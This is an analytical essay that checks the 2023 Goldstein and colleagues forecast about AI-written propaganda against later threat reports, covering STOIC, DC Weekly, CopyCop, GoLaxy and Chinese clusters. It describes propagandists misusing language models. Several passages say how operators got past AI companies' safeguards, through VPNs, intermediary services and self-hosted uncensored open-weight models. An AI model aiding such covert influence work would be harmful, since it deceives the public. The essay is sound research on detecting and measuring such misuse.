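# The 2023 Forecast of AI-Written Propaganda by Goldstein and Colleagues, Compared with Observed Influence Operations

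## What the 2023 report predicted and how it can be checked

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway a target audience's opinions. The message may be true or false, and the people behind it may work for a government, a party or a private client. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, ran accounts whose operators posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and in 2016 it used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Some operators try to persuade, while others try to stir up people who already agree with them or flood a conversation so that an awkward story gets less attention.

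A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text on request. Its developers train it to predict the next word, and with enough data and computing power it also learns to summarise, translate, hold a conversation and imitate a style. Such a model could do some of the work of an influence operation, which needs somebody to write its posts, comments and fake news articles, often in a foreign language.

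Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, asked what would happen to covert propaganda once a machine could write it. The six authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, which developed GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. In October 2021 they held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning, then spent the following months turning a white paper and the discussion into a report. The report does not represent a consensus of the participants. The language models of 2022 were weak by later standards. Even the best lost coherence over long passages and could produce only about 1,500 words at a time, and they noted that no free online tool yet produced state-of-the-art text at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT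 weeks before they published the report.

### The seven predictions

Goldstein and colleagues sorted their predictions using the ABC scheme of the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors who run a campaign, the behaviour they use to spread it and its content. Investigators look at all three because a campaign can be honest in one respect and deceptive in another, as when real activists buy fake amplification or fake accounts spread true stories.

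| Dimension | Predicted change | Reason the authors gave | Verb in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, and more varied ones | Cheaper text makes campaigns attractive to more people | "may" |
| Actors | Outsourced firms become more important | Influence-for-hire firms that automate writing gain an edge | "may" |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | Automated writing makes campaigns easier to expand | "will" |
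| Behaviour | Existing tactics become more efficient | Costly work, such as testing messages on several platforms, gets cheaper | "may" |
| Behaviour | New tactics emerge | Models can write personalised text in real time, as in one-on-one chatbots | "may" |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models can outwrite propagandists who do not know the target's language or culture | "may" |
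| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Models can vary the wording, so operators no longer need copypasta, the identical posts that often expose a fake network | "will" |

Some of the forecast rested on things people had already done. One researcher had given a public model extra training on posts from the forum 4chan and then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, an older model, to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that political actors could do the same. On scale, they cited an experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally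 often on others. Goldstein and colleagues also included a short cost calculation. Because the demonstrations were all by researchers or hobbyists, they are much better evidence of what was possible than of what propagandists would choose to do.

Two of the predictions are also more modest than their headings suggest. The one about persuasion compares a model with a propagandist who writes the target's language badly, so a model that writes like an ordinary competent native speaker would fulfil it. For the prediction about outsourcing, Goldstein and colleagues observed that political actors were already turning to influence-for-hire firms, independently of any progress in AI. Growth in that trade after 2023 is therefore weak evidence for the prediction unless the firms won business because they automated.

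### How firmly the authors put them

Goldstein and colleagues expressed "high confidence" in only one judgment, that language models would be useful for influence operations, and immediately added that the exact nature of the use was unclear. Their table lists seven "potential" changes, with a reason for each. Five of the reasons use "may". The other two use "will" to describe capabilities: campaigns will be *easier* to scale, and models will *allow* varied wording. Neither is a prediction that campaigns will be larger or that fewer will be discovered.

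Goldstein and colleagues made stronger claims elsewhere. In the body of the report, they wrote that they believed models "will improve the content, reduce the cost, and increase the scale of campaigns". In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, the summary that Stanford posted, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues judged that models "will likely transform online influence operations". But they introduced the report's section on technical developments with a warning that its projections were not explicit forecasts, and they described many of the report's scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities. They did not estimate the size of the seven changes, and the closest they came to giving a date was "the medium term".

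This makes the predictions hard to prove wrong. A change that has not happened may still come, because the medium term may not be over, and a single case anywhere is enough to confirm that something "may" happen. A grader who accepts those terms will mark nearly every prediction correct. It seems fairer to read each prediction as a claim about direction, as most readers did, and to ask whether the change happened, how large it was, and whether the model caused it.

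The second question matters because a simple count of "AI-enabled" operations doesn't distinguish between minor and extensive uses of AI. Every network disclosed in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had used some generative AI, but the uses ranged from making a profile photo to automating the production of text, images and video. The third question matters because propagandists were already growing in number, hiring contractors and changing tactics before they had language models, and they would have done some of what they did after 2023 anyway.

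### From writing to reach

According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute what it writes, and an audience that the material can sway. They drew up this sequence to organise their list of defences, but it is also a good guide to what their predictions leave open.

Better models improve the first stage, and cheap public tools improve the second. The operator still needs accounts that don't get taken down, websites that people visit, or money for advertising, and then has to interest somebody. Of the seven predictions, the one about discovery concerns distribution and the one about persuasion concerns the audience, but the other five could all come true even if nobody read the propaganda.

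That was a common outcome before language models arrived. In October 2022 Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, linking three to China and three to Iran. Renée DiResta, one of the 2023 report's six authors, helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers analysed the data with a team at the Atlantic Council. DiResta recounts in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. These operators already had enough text, so a tool that let them write ten times as much would not have solved their main problem, which was getting people to engage with it.

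One exception is an operation that aims to distract, which may gain from volume even if the quality is low. Goldstein and colleagues described a second kind of harm, in which people who learn that fake accounts are everywhere start to doubt genuine sources too. That could happen even when investigators catch the operation early, and none of the seven predictions covers it.

Researchers need some way to say how far an operation got. The usual yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. It has six categories:

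1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

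Nimmo designed the scale so that investigators could compare operations in real time, using evidence that others can check. It measures how far the material travelled and who picked it up, but not whether anybody changed their mind, so a low rating is stronger evidence of failure than a high one is of persuasion. The top category is a slightly odd mixture because one of its criteria, a call for violence, is a feature of the message, and an operation with no audience could include one.

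The scale is also less suited to operations that do not need wide exposure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, criticises it for missing them, and quotes an April 2025 call by the AI company Anthropic for measures of relationship building and community integration. The objection is reasonable for the tactic that the 2023 report singled out as new, because a chatbot that talks to one person at a time might never leave Category 1, however well it worked.

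### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what anyone knows about propagandists' use of language models comes from threat reports, which companies publish about operations they have found and removed. Meta has the longest record, and its own list begins in September 2017. It published monthly reports for much of 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones from 2022 to May 2025, then moved to two a year, with reports in March and August 2026. OpenAI began publishing threat reports about two years before its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and DiResta describes another from June.

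Microsoft also still publishes, but the subject has become less prominent in its main security report. Microsoft (2025) included a section on governments' abuse of AI in influence operations in its annual Digital Defense Report. The contents list of the next edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, has no such heading (Microsoft, 2026). That edition's ten takeaways concern cybersecurity, apart from a passage on how synthetic content makes people easier to manipulate and less willing to trust legitimate sources.

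These reports draw on evidence that outsiders lack. A platform can see login patterns, device information and internet addresses, and Meta usually gives the number of accounts it removed, how many people followed them and what the operators spent on advertising. An AI company can see what an operator asked its model to write. But the reports cover only operations that somebody caught. This matters most for the prediction that propaganda will become harder to discover, because an operation that nobody discovered would appear in no report. Even a hundred detected operations would be very poor evidence that defenders catch most operations, though they would be good evidence that propagandists use language models.

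Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI sees the drafting, and Meta sees the accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Operators may also use several AI models at different stages, as OpenAI found with a Chinese influence operator. The companies sometimes share information, and Meta found one Russian network in 2026 after reviewing information from OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, leave a larger gap in the evidence. Goldstein and colleagues expected propagandists to "gravitate towards open-source alternatives" if companies restricted access to the best models. To the extent that this has happened, any count of AI use is a minimum, because the makers of those models have no logs to examine.

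OpenAI now supplies much of the evidence on whether the forecast was right, but it also employed or contracted two of the six forecasters. The forecasters themselves warned that working for AI developers might bias their perspective. Nimmo, whose scale is used to grade the operations, has become one of OpenAI's threat investigators. A company that sells language models has an interest in reporting that it catches abusers and that they achieve little, so its findings of low reach deserve some suspicion, though they may still be true. In one 2026 case, a Clemson University researcher reconstructed part of what looks like the same Chinese network that OpenAI had exposed, and also found almost no audience.

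Outside checks of that kind used to be routine. DiResta, who is defending her own former work, writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, and that its researchers sometimes disagreed with the platform's account. Platforms have since largely stopped sharing the data, and the observatory has shut down. She is right that, when reading a takedown, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact."

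Even perfect reporting from 2024 onwards would need a baseline for comparison. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop with sixteen investigators and researchers. Of the 86 publications they reviewed on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies. They argue that a serious measurement has to establish how to detect AI content reliably, what baseline to measure change against, whether the system is a controlled one like a hospital or a sprawling one like a society, and what else might explain the result.

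Influence operations do badly on nearly all of these. Detection is a partial exception, because an AI company that can see its own model drafting a post doesn't have to guess who wrote it. There is no baseline, because most earlier work consists of separate case studies that nobody has put into comparable form. Nobody can therefore compare how much propaganda a typical operation produced in 2020 with how much one produces in 2026. Public opinion is also a sprawling system, and Lai and colleagues add that even the relation between how much an operator produces and how many people it reaches is complex and nonlinear.

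The best substitute is probably to compare a long-running operator's work before and after it adopted language models. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta publicly attributed in 2022, is an obvious candidate. But an operator's work can also change for other reasons. By 2026 Doppelganger's operators had split one high-volume campaign into several smaller ones, which Meta says was a result of years of pressure from defenders.

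## Who uses language models for propaganda

Cost is one limit on who can run an influence operation. Most campaigns have needed many fake personas, extensive automation or a steady supply of new material, all of which cost money. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that language models would lower these costs and help operators avoid cultural mistakes that reveal them as foreign, so more people could run a campaign. Their examples were the 4chan bot known as GPT-4chan and the Idaho Medicaid comments.

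Goldstein and colleagues also argued that an AI company that screened its customers would probably let in some influence-for-hire firms, because these look like ordinary marketing or PR agencies and do ordinary marketing work. This explains how a firm would get access to a model, but not why it would win more business if its clients could get the same model themselves.

### What ChatGPT changed

One of the 2023 report's unknowns was when a free, easy-to-use text generator would appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was more or less that tool, in November 2022, before the report came out.

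Goldstein and colleagues expected that existing propagandists who knew nothing about machine learning might start using language models, and that firms and private individuals who had stayed out of propaganda might enter as costs fell. As a precedent for the first change, they had AI-generated profile photos, which became common in influence operations once websites offered such faces to any visitor. Only new entrants would support the prediction that the number of propagandists would grow, because an existing troll farm that adopts ChatGPT doesn't add to the total.

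### The first five operations

OpenAI published its first set of cases in May 2024. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covered five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months, and three of them were well-established:

- Doppelganger, the long-running Russian campaign, used the models to write comments and to translate and edit articles.
- Spamouflage, a Chinese network that researchers first described in 2019, used them for posts, research and debugging code. The FBI has attributed some of its earlier activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security.
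- The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian organisation that researchers had studied since 2018, used them to write and proofread articles for its website.

The other two were Bad Grammar, a previously unreported Russian operation, and a campaign by an Israeli company called STOIC. Bad Grammar's operators used OpenAI's models to debug code for posting automatically on Telegram, then to write political comments in Russian and English, which they posted from at least a dozen accounts.

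That makes three established actors and at most two new ones. Even two may be too many, because an operation can run for a long time before anyone reports it. Bad Grammar sometimes had several personas argue opposite sides under the same post, which investigators had already seen in Russian operations, so its operators may have run earlier campaigns.

### STOIC

STOIC, a political marketing and business intelligence company in Tel Aviv, is the clearest early example of the kind of firm that the 2023 report described. TechSpot found that its website advertised its use of generative AI. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that the firm had used to write web articles and social media comments. The firm had also used OpenAI's models to invent personas, specifying details such as age, gender and location. The models refused when the operators asked for personal information about Israelis who had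 commented on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation.

Most of the material was about the war in Gaza. Different parts of the campaign attacked the UN relief agency for Palestinians, accused American student protesters of promoting antisemitism, warned Canadians about "radical Islamists" and portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. Four websites posed as activist groups. Other posts, in Hebrew, praised the Histadrut's leaders. In May 2024 the network began criticising India's ruling party, and OpenAI disrupted some of that activity within 24 hours. The operators had apparently also begun preparing a campaign in Ghana.

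*Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's removal of 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and commented on posts by news organisations and American lawmakers. Meta judged that AI had probably written some of these comments, many of which were unrelated to the posts they appeared under. One comment that OpenAI traced, about Qatar buying up America, was a reply to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

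The rest of the work relied on older methods. The operators kept replacing accounts that Meta's automated systems disabled, probably with new ones from account farms. They also seem to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Neither company named a client, but the New York Times soon reported, in an article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the pro-Israel campaign in 2023 and allocated about $2 million to it. The Times cited four Israeli officials and documents about the operation. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports (Michigan Public, 2024).

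STOIC's accounts sometimes switched subjects, for instance from Canada to India or the Histadrut. This suggests that STOIC reused the same fake people for different jobs, which a language model makes easier because it can write about any of these subjects on request. But nothing in the public record suggests that the ministry hired STOIC because of its AI, or that it wouldn't have hired a similar firm in 2020.

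### Later cases

In June 2025 OpenAI described another commercial case, High Five, which it connected to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators asked ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer per comment. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation, including the claim that it had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda.

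A minority of these accounts' output was ordinary commercial marketing. This fits the 2023 argument about access well, because a company with real marketing clients has an obvious reason to hold a ChatGPT account.

Five more influence operations appeared in the same report. OpenAI had first disrupted one of them, the probably Iranian operation Storm-2035, in August 2024, and Meta had reported another, a Chinese network, in 2022. The other three were newly reported, and OpenAI traced two to China and one to Russia, with varying confidence.

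A much more alarming story appeared two months later. Brett Goldstein (not the Goldstein who led the 2023 report) and Brett Benson, both of Vanderbilt University, had found 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In them, GoLaxy described a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. The company claimed it could already follow political situations, "target in real time" and "perform rapid counterattacks", as quoted by Thomson in The Register. It was also building profiles of thousands of Americans, according to the researchers' account in The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

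The two researchers described AI-driven propaganda as "operational, sophisticated" in an essay quoted by the AI Incident Database. Vanderbilt University's own announcement, *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), was a little more cautious, saying that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" such campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denies that it is affiliated with any government agency or supports Beijing's activities in either place. Defense One (2025) reported that there was no public confirmation of direct government control.

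In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The documents suggest that the company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona posted from a single device with a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which made the system harder to expand. The documents are therefore good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but much weaker evidence of what it had delivered. Ohlberg also notes that GoLaxy has publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients, so its denial of any government affiliation does not rule out work for them.

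The most recent cases are two Chinese clusters described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and used ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build credible Facebook accounts and keep backups in case Facebook removed them.

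The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments attacking American trade and technology policy. The operators asked for images of Trump but none of Xi Jinping. One operator called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since it depends on data centres and was a target of related accounts. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting a legitimate debate.

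### Are there more propagandists?

The three OpenAI reports describe thirteen influence operations between them. They are a selection from the company's disclosures, so the proportions are only suggestive.

| Report | Actors known before | Newly reported, no company identified | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Doppelganger, Spamouflage, IUVM | Bad Grammar | STOIC |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Storm-2035, Uncle Spam | Sneer Review, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite | Comm&Sense (High Five) |
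| OpenAI, June 2026 | None | Tech and Tariffs | Probable private contractor (Data Center Bandwagon) |

Five of the thirteen operations were run by known actors. Eleven probably came from Russia, China or Iran, all of which were running influence operations long before ChatGPT. None was the work of a lone hobbyist like the one behind GPT-4chan. The best candidate for a newcomer is Comm&Sense, whose Facebook accounts seem to date from December 2024 and whose TikTok channels began posting in February 2025, but the company may have done similar work by hand before then. Another candidate is CopyCop, a Russian network of AI-written news sites.

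There is also little evidence that language models have led to a greater variety of propagandists. OpenAI has caught operators in Israel, the Philippines and Rwanda, but Meta and Twitter had already removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries by the time of the 2023 report.

Newcomers may be common but rarely identified, because investigators often recognise an operation by matching it to an earlier one. OpenAI linked accounts to the Doppelganger campaign partly because their articles appeared on websites that others had already attributed to it. A newcomer has no such history, so a volunteer on a local election campaign who asks ChatGPT for fifty supportive comments looks much like any other user.

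Beginners make mistakes, and platforms do catch small operators. Franklin and colleagues found that most of the fake activity they had removed ahead of the 2024 European elections was domestic, and that many of the clusters had links to local candidates or campaigns. The tactics included liking, sharing and commenting on politicians' posts to make them look popular. Small political actors were therefore already using fake activity, and their methods were so cheap that the cost of writing is unlikely to have kept others out.

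Language models have almost certainly given more people the capacity to run an influence operation, and strictly speaking, the 2023 argument supports only that claim. Nobody has shown that many of these people have used that capacity. The observed cases mostly involve existing propagandists who began using language models.

### Have outsourced firms gained?

Companies feature more prominently than hobbyists. Besides the three in the table, they include GoLaxy and a commercial influence service that, according to Anthropic, used its model. But the trade was growing before any of them had a language model. In China, for example, Ohlberg traces a large for-profit industry to the Communist Party's fear of public anger. A 2016 directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism, and thousands of these units now buy monitoring services. Many vendors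 also sell systems for managing the people who post pro-government comments.

These firms are short of staff who can write well in foreign languages, and Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease that shortage as they move onto Western platforms. She reports that companies are already profiting from adding models such as DeepSeek's R1 to their products. This is the best available evidence that AI has strengthened the trade, but it doesn't show that firms with AI are taking business from firms without it, or that governments now outsource work they would otherwise have done themselves.

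Cheap AI-written text could even reduce demand for the firms, since a ministry can ask a chatbot for comments without hiring anyone. Besides text, STOIC could offer fake accounts and some distance between the message and whoever paid for it. Governments also still keep large staffs. OpenAI's February 2026 report described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose draft status report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Outsourced firms do seem to be becoming more important, as predicted, but the claim that automation would be the reason remains unproven.

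Legitimate marketing work may explain how STOIC and Comm&Sense got access to language models, but such work was apparently not necessary. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the operators of both 2026 clusters used VPNs to get around the restriction. Part of Doppelganger had reached the models through an intermediary service that helped people in Russia do the same.

### Norms against using the models

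Goldstein and colleagues left open whether norms would restrain propagandists who had access to language models. They used a definition of a norm from political science, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". They suggested that states might agree not to use language models for propaganda, or that the marketing industry might refuse to sell such campaigns to politicians. Researchers had set a small precedent when several of them signed an open letter condemning GPT-4chan.

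Something like a norm against covert influence operations has formed among AI developers. OpenAI forbids them in its usage policies, bans the accounts it catches, and shares technical evidence with other companies. Google and Anthropic also publish threat reports. However, these are rules that companies impose on their customers, and Comm&Sense apparently tried several times to return after its ban.

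The cases show little restraint among propagandists and their clients in using generative AI. STOIC treated it as a selling point, and GoLaxy built its pitch around it. Chikli and GoLaxy denied involvement in the campaigns attributed to them, which suggests that being caught running covert propaganda still carries some shame, but they said little about whether a person or a machine had written the posts.

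## How much is produced, and with what tactics

Goldstein and colleagues' three predictions about behaviour concern scale, efficiency and new tactics. The first two depend on whether language models make propaganda cheaper to write. This wasn't obvious in 2022, because much of the models' output was unusable and someone had to read it all to find the usable text.

### The cost of writing

Suppose an operation needs n posts and pays its staff a wage of w an hour, and that each of them can write Lₕ posts an hour. Writing everything by hand costs:

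n·w / Lₕ

If a model writes the drafts, the staff only have to review them, which they can do at a faster rate of Lᵣ an hour. But only a share p of the drafts is usable, so they have to review n/p drafts to end up with n posts. Ignoring the cost of running the model, which is usually tiny, the bill is:

n·w / (p·Lᵣ)

The model is therefore cheaper when Lᵣ/Lₕ > 1/p. For example, if one draft in five is usable, a person must review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post for the model to save money.

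Staff who can write 10 posts or review 100 drafts in an hour would need 100 hours to write 1,000 posts by hand. If a model writes the drafts and a fifth of them are usable (p = 0.2), staff must review 5,000 drafts, which takes 50 hours. Even this model saves 50 of the 90 hours that a perfect one would save. At p = 0.9 the job takes about 11 hours, 10 of which would remain even if every draft were usable, so an operator who wants to save much more time has to post drafts that nobody has checked.

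Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put wage figures into a fuller version of this formula. Job adverts and news stories about Russian troll farms suggested pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review a model's drafts, so Musser, who was also one of the 2023 report's six authors, drew on studies of programmers with AI assistants and assumed that reviewing was two to ten times as fast as writing. Musser then ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges.

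On average, the model became worth using once about 25% of its output was usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% was usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two thirds of what it would otherwise have spent on writing. Estimates of the saving range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

This is a large percentage of a fairly small sum. In the data Twitter had released by the end of 2021, only three countries' operations (Serbia's, Saudi Arabia's and Turkey's) had passed 10 million tweets. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a handwritten post, the $2 million that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs reportedly allocated to STOIC's campaign would have paid for about 4.5 million posts. That is probably far more than STOIC's accounts ever posted, so most of the money must have gone on something else.

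Both calculations leave out distribution, and Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts. If writing is a fifth of an operation's budget, cutting writing costs by 70% reduces total costs by only 14%. An operation that posts ten times as much may also lose its accounts faster.

### Has output grown?

The best evidence comes from a single website, DC Weekly, which claimed to be an American news outlet and had invented journalists and a professional-looking design. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses posts collected before the exposure to compare the site's output before and after it adopted a language model.

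They dated the change to 20 September 2023. Until then, the site had copied every story word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, replacing the outlet's name with its own where necessary. From then on the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

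Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after it switched to AI. The comparison is conservative because output had slowed in the two months before the switch, and they used the busier period before that as their baseline. However, they had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same time.

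The cost formula doesn't explain the increase very well, because DC Weekly had been copying and pasting its articles, which is about as cheap as production gets. A likelier explanation is that the model gave the operators more to copy. Before September they depended on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they could take a Fox News story or a Russian-language one and have the model translate it or change its tone. Some articles accidentally included traces of the instructions, such as a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump and cast Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Other leaked notes showed that the model also scored stories for importance. An article about alleged abuses at the American tax authority got 75. The operators presumably used these scores to choose what to publish.

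The site also covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and measured how evenly each article spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the result held when they varied the number of topics. They also compared June with October and found much more about guns and crime in October, even after controlling for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

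Most of these articles were ordinary news, and their constant flow made DC Weekly look like a real news site. The operators used the site for narrative laundering, which means getting a propagandist's claims repeated by sources that readers trust. The important stories were a dozen or so careful inventions, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. More than doubling the ordinary news may have helped readers believe the false stories, but it does not mean that the amount of propaganda doubled.

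After the exposure, similar sites appeared under the names of other supposed American newspapers. The security company Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, CopyCop was publishing over 19,000 articles a month when Recorded Future released its report in May 2024, using AI to plagiarise, translate and edit mainstream journalism. Recorded Future (2024) noted that John Mark Dougan, DC Weekly's reported owner, said he was an American citizen who owned the new sites himself and denied that they belonged to a Russian operation.

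In a June 2024 update, Recorded Future (2024) reported that CopyCop had registered 120 sites in three days to target the American election, and had credited its articles to more than 1,000 author profiles. The new AI-written material had received little or no amplification on social media. SC Media reported that the network then used 94 sites to target Germany's election of February 2025, and at least 200 more from March. These posed as news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers in countries including Canada and Armenia.

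Website counts exaggerate growth somewhat, since anyone can register a hundred domains and fill them with variations on the same articles. But they show that the network's operators could replace a site almost as soon as somebody exposed it, which may be the most useful result of being able to generate text cheaply.

The network also seems to have stopped depending on Western AI companies. Recorded Future (2025) found evidence that it was running its own uncensored models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3. Musser estimated that once a campaign passed roughly 130,000 posts, adapting an open model for $600 would cost less than using a comparable commercial model that carried a 0.1% chance of detection for each post. CopyCop would reach that number in seven months at its 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because Musser's estimate was for tweets and CopyCop publishes articles. An operator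 may also choose an open model for a reason other than cost, such as wanting one that never refuses.

The prediction about scale has good support for fake news sites but rather little for social media, where operators could already post more than people would read. At its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces a week. CopyCop's output in 2024 was more than four times as large, but rewritten news articles are much easier to produce than memes and fake personas. Other propagandists had reached huge volumes without AI. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million comments a year, written by large numbers of officials.

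### Saving labour

The 2023 report's main example of a tactic that would become cheaper was cross-platform testing, in which operators try a message on one platform and take it to others if people respond. The closest match in OpenAI's June 2026 report is a plan by the Data Center Bandwagon operators, who proposed in their work report on Facebook to test topics, formats and audiences repeatedly, using both unpaid posts and adverts.

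Most of the operators' requests were more routine. The same group asked for code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms. It also used ChatGPT for clerical tasks such as extracting usernames, removing hyperlinks and formatting data for spreadsheets. Every fake account requires this kind of work, although it doesn't persuade anyone.

Translation probably saves more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some of its operators were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and they gave ChatGPT instructions in English or Russian. It produced articles in Argentinian Spanish, which they posted on fake local news pages, and comments, which they posted under those articles. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.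 The cost formula assumes that the staff could have written the posts themselves, only more slowly. Operators who don't know the language would have to hire someone who does, so the formula understates their savings.

Bulk comments are the most common product. One example comes from Sneer Review, a probably Chinese operation that OpenAI reported in June 2025, named after its campaign against a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that it had met with widespread backlash. They also spread a video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw them generate 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199 on TikTok. Faking a crowd is a much older tactic than ChatGPT, but here a model seems to have written most of the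 comments.

Sneer Review's operators also used ChatGPT for office work, which Goldstein and colleagues had not listed. They had it write what looks like an internal performance review, with timelines, the platforms they had targeted and the routine for maintaining accounts, starting with logging in to check that each one still worked. They also had it write an essay on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law.

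OpenAI's February 2026 report gives a much fuller example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to the status reports, operators used more than 100 tactics. These included announcing a living dissident's death with a fake obituary and gravestone photographs, opening dozens of accounts that imitated another critic so that people searching for the real one would find the copies, and filing thousands of complaints to get that critic's account restricted. They also claimed that operators had once disguised themselves as American immigration officials to warn a dissident. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these claims but could not confirm others.

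In October 2025 the same user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan involved negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

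The user's unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Status reports can make such an operation look productive even if hardly anyone saw the posts, which may be why operators put effort into the reports. Similarly, operators in Russia used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

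The Chinese user's reports described tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight Chinese models. Operators may well write their posts with those models and use ChatGPT only for documents that seem harmless. OpenAI would then see mainly the documents, even if paperwork were not the main use of AI in propaganda.

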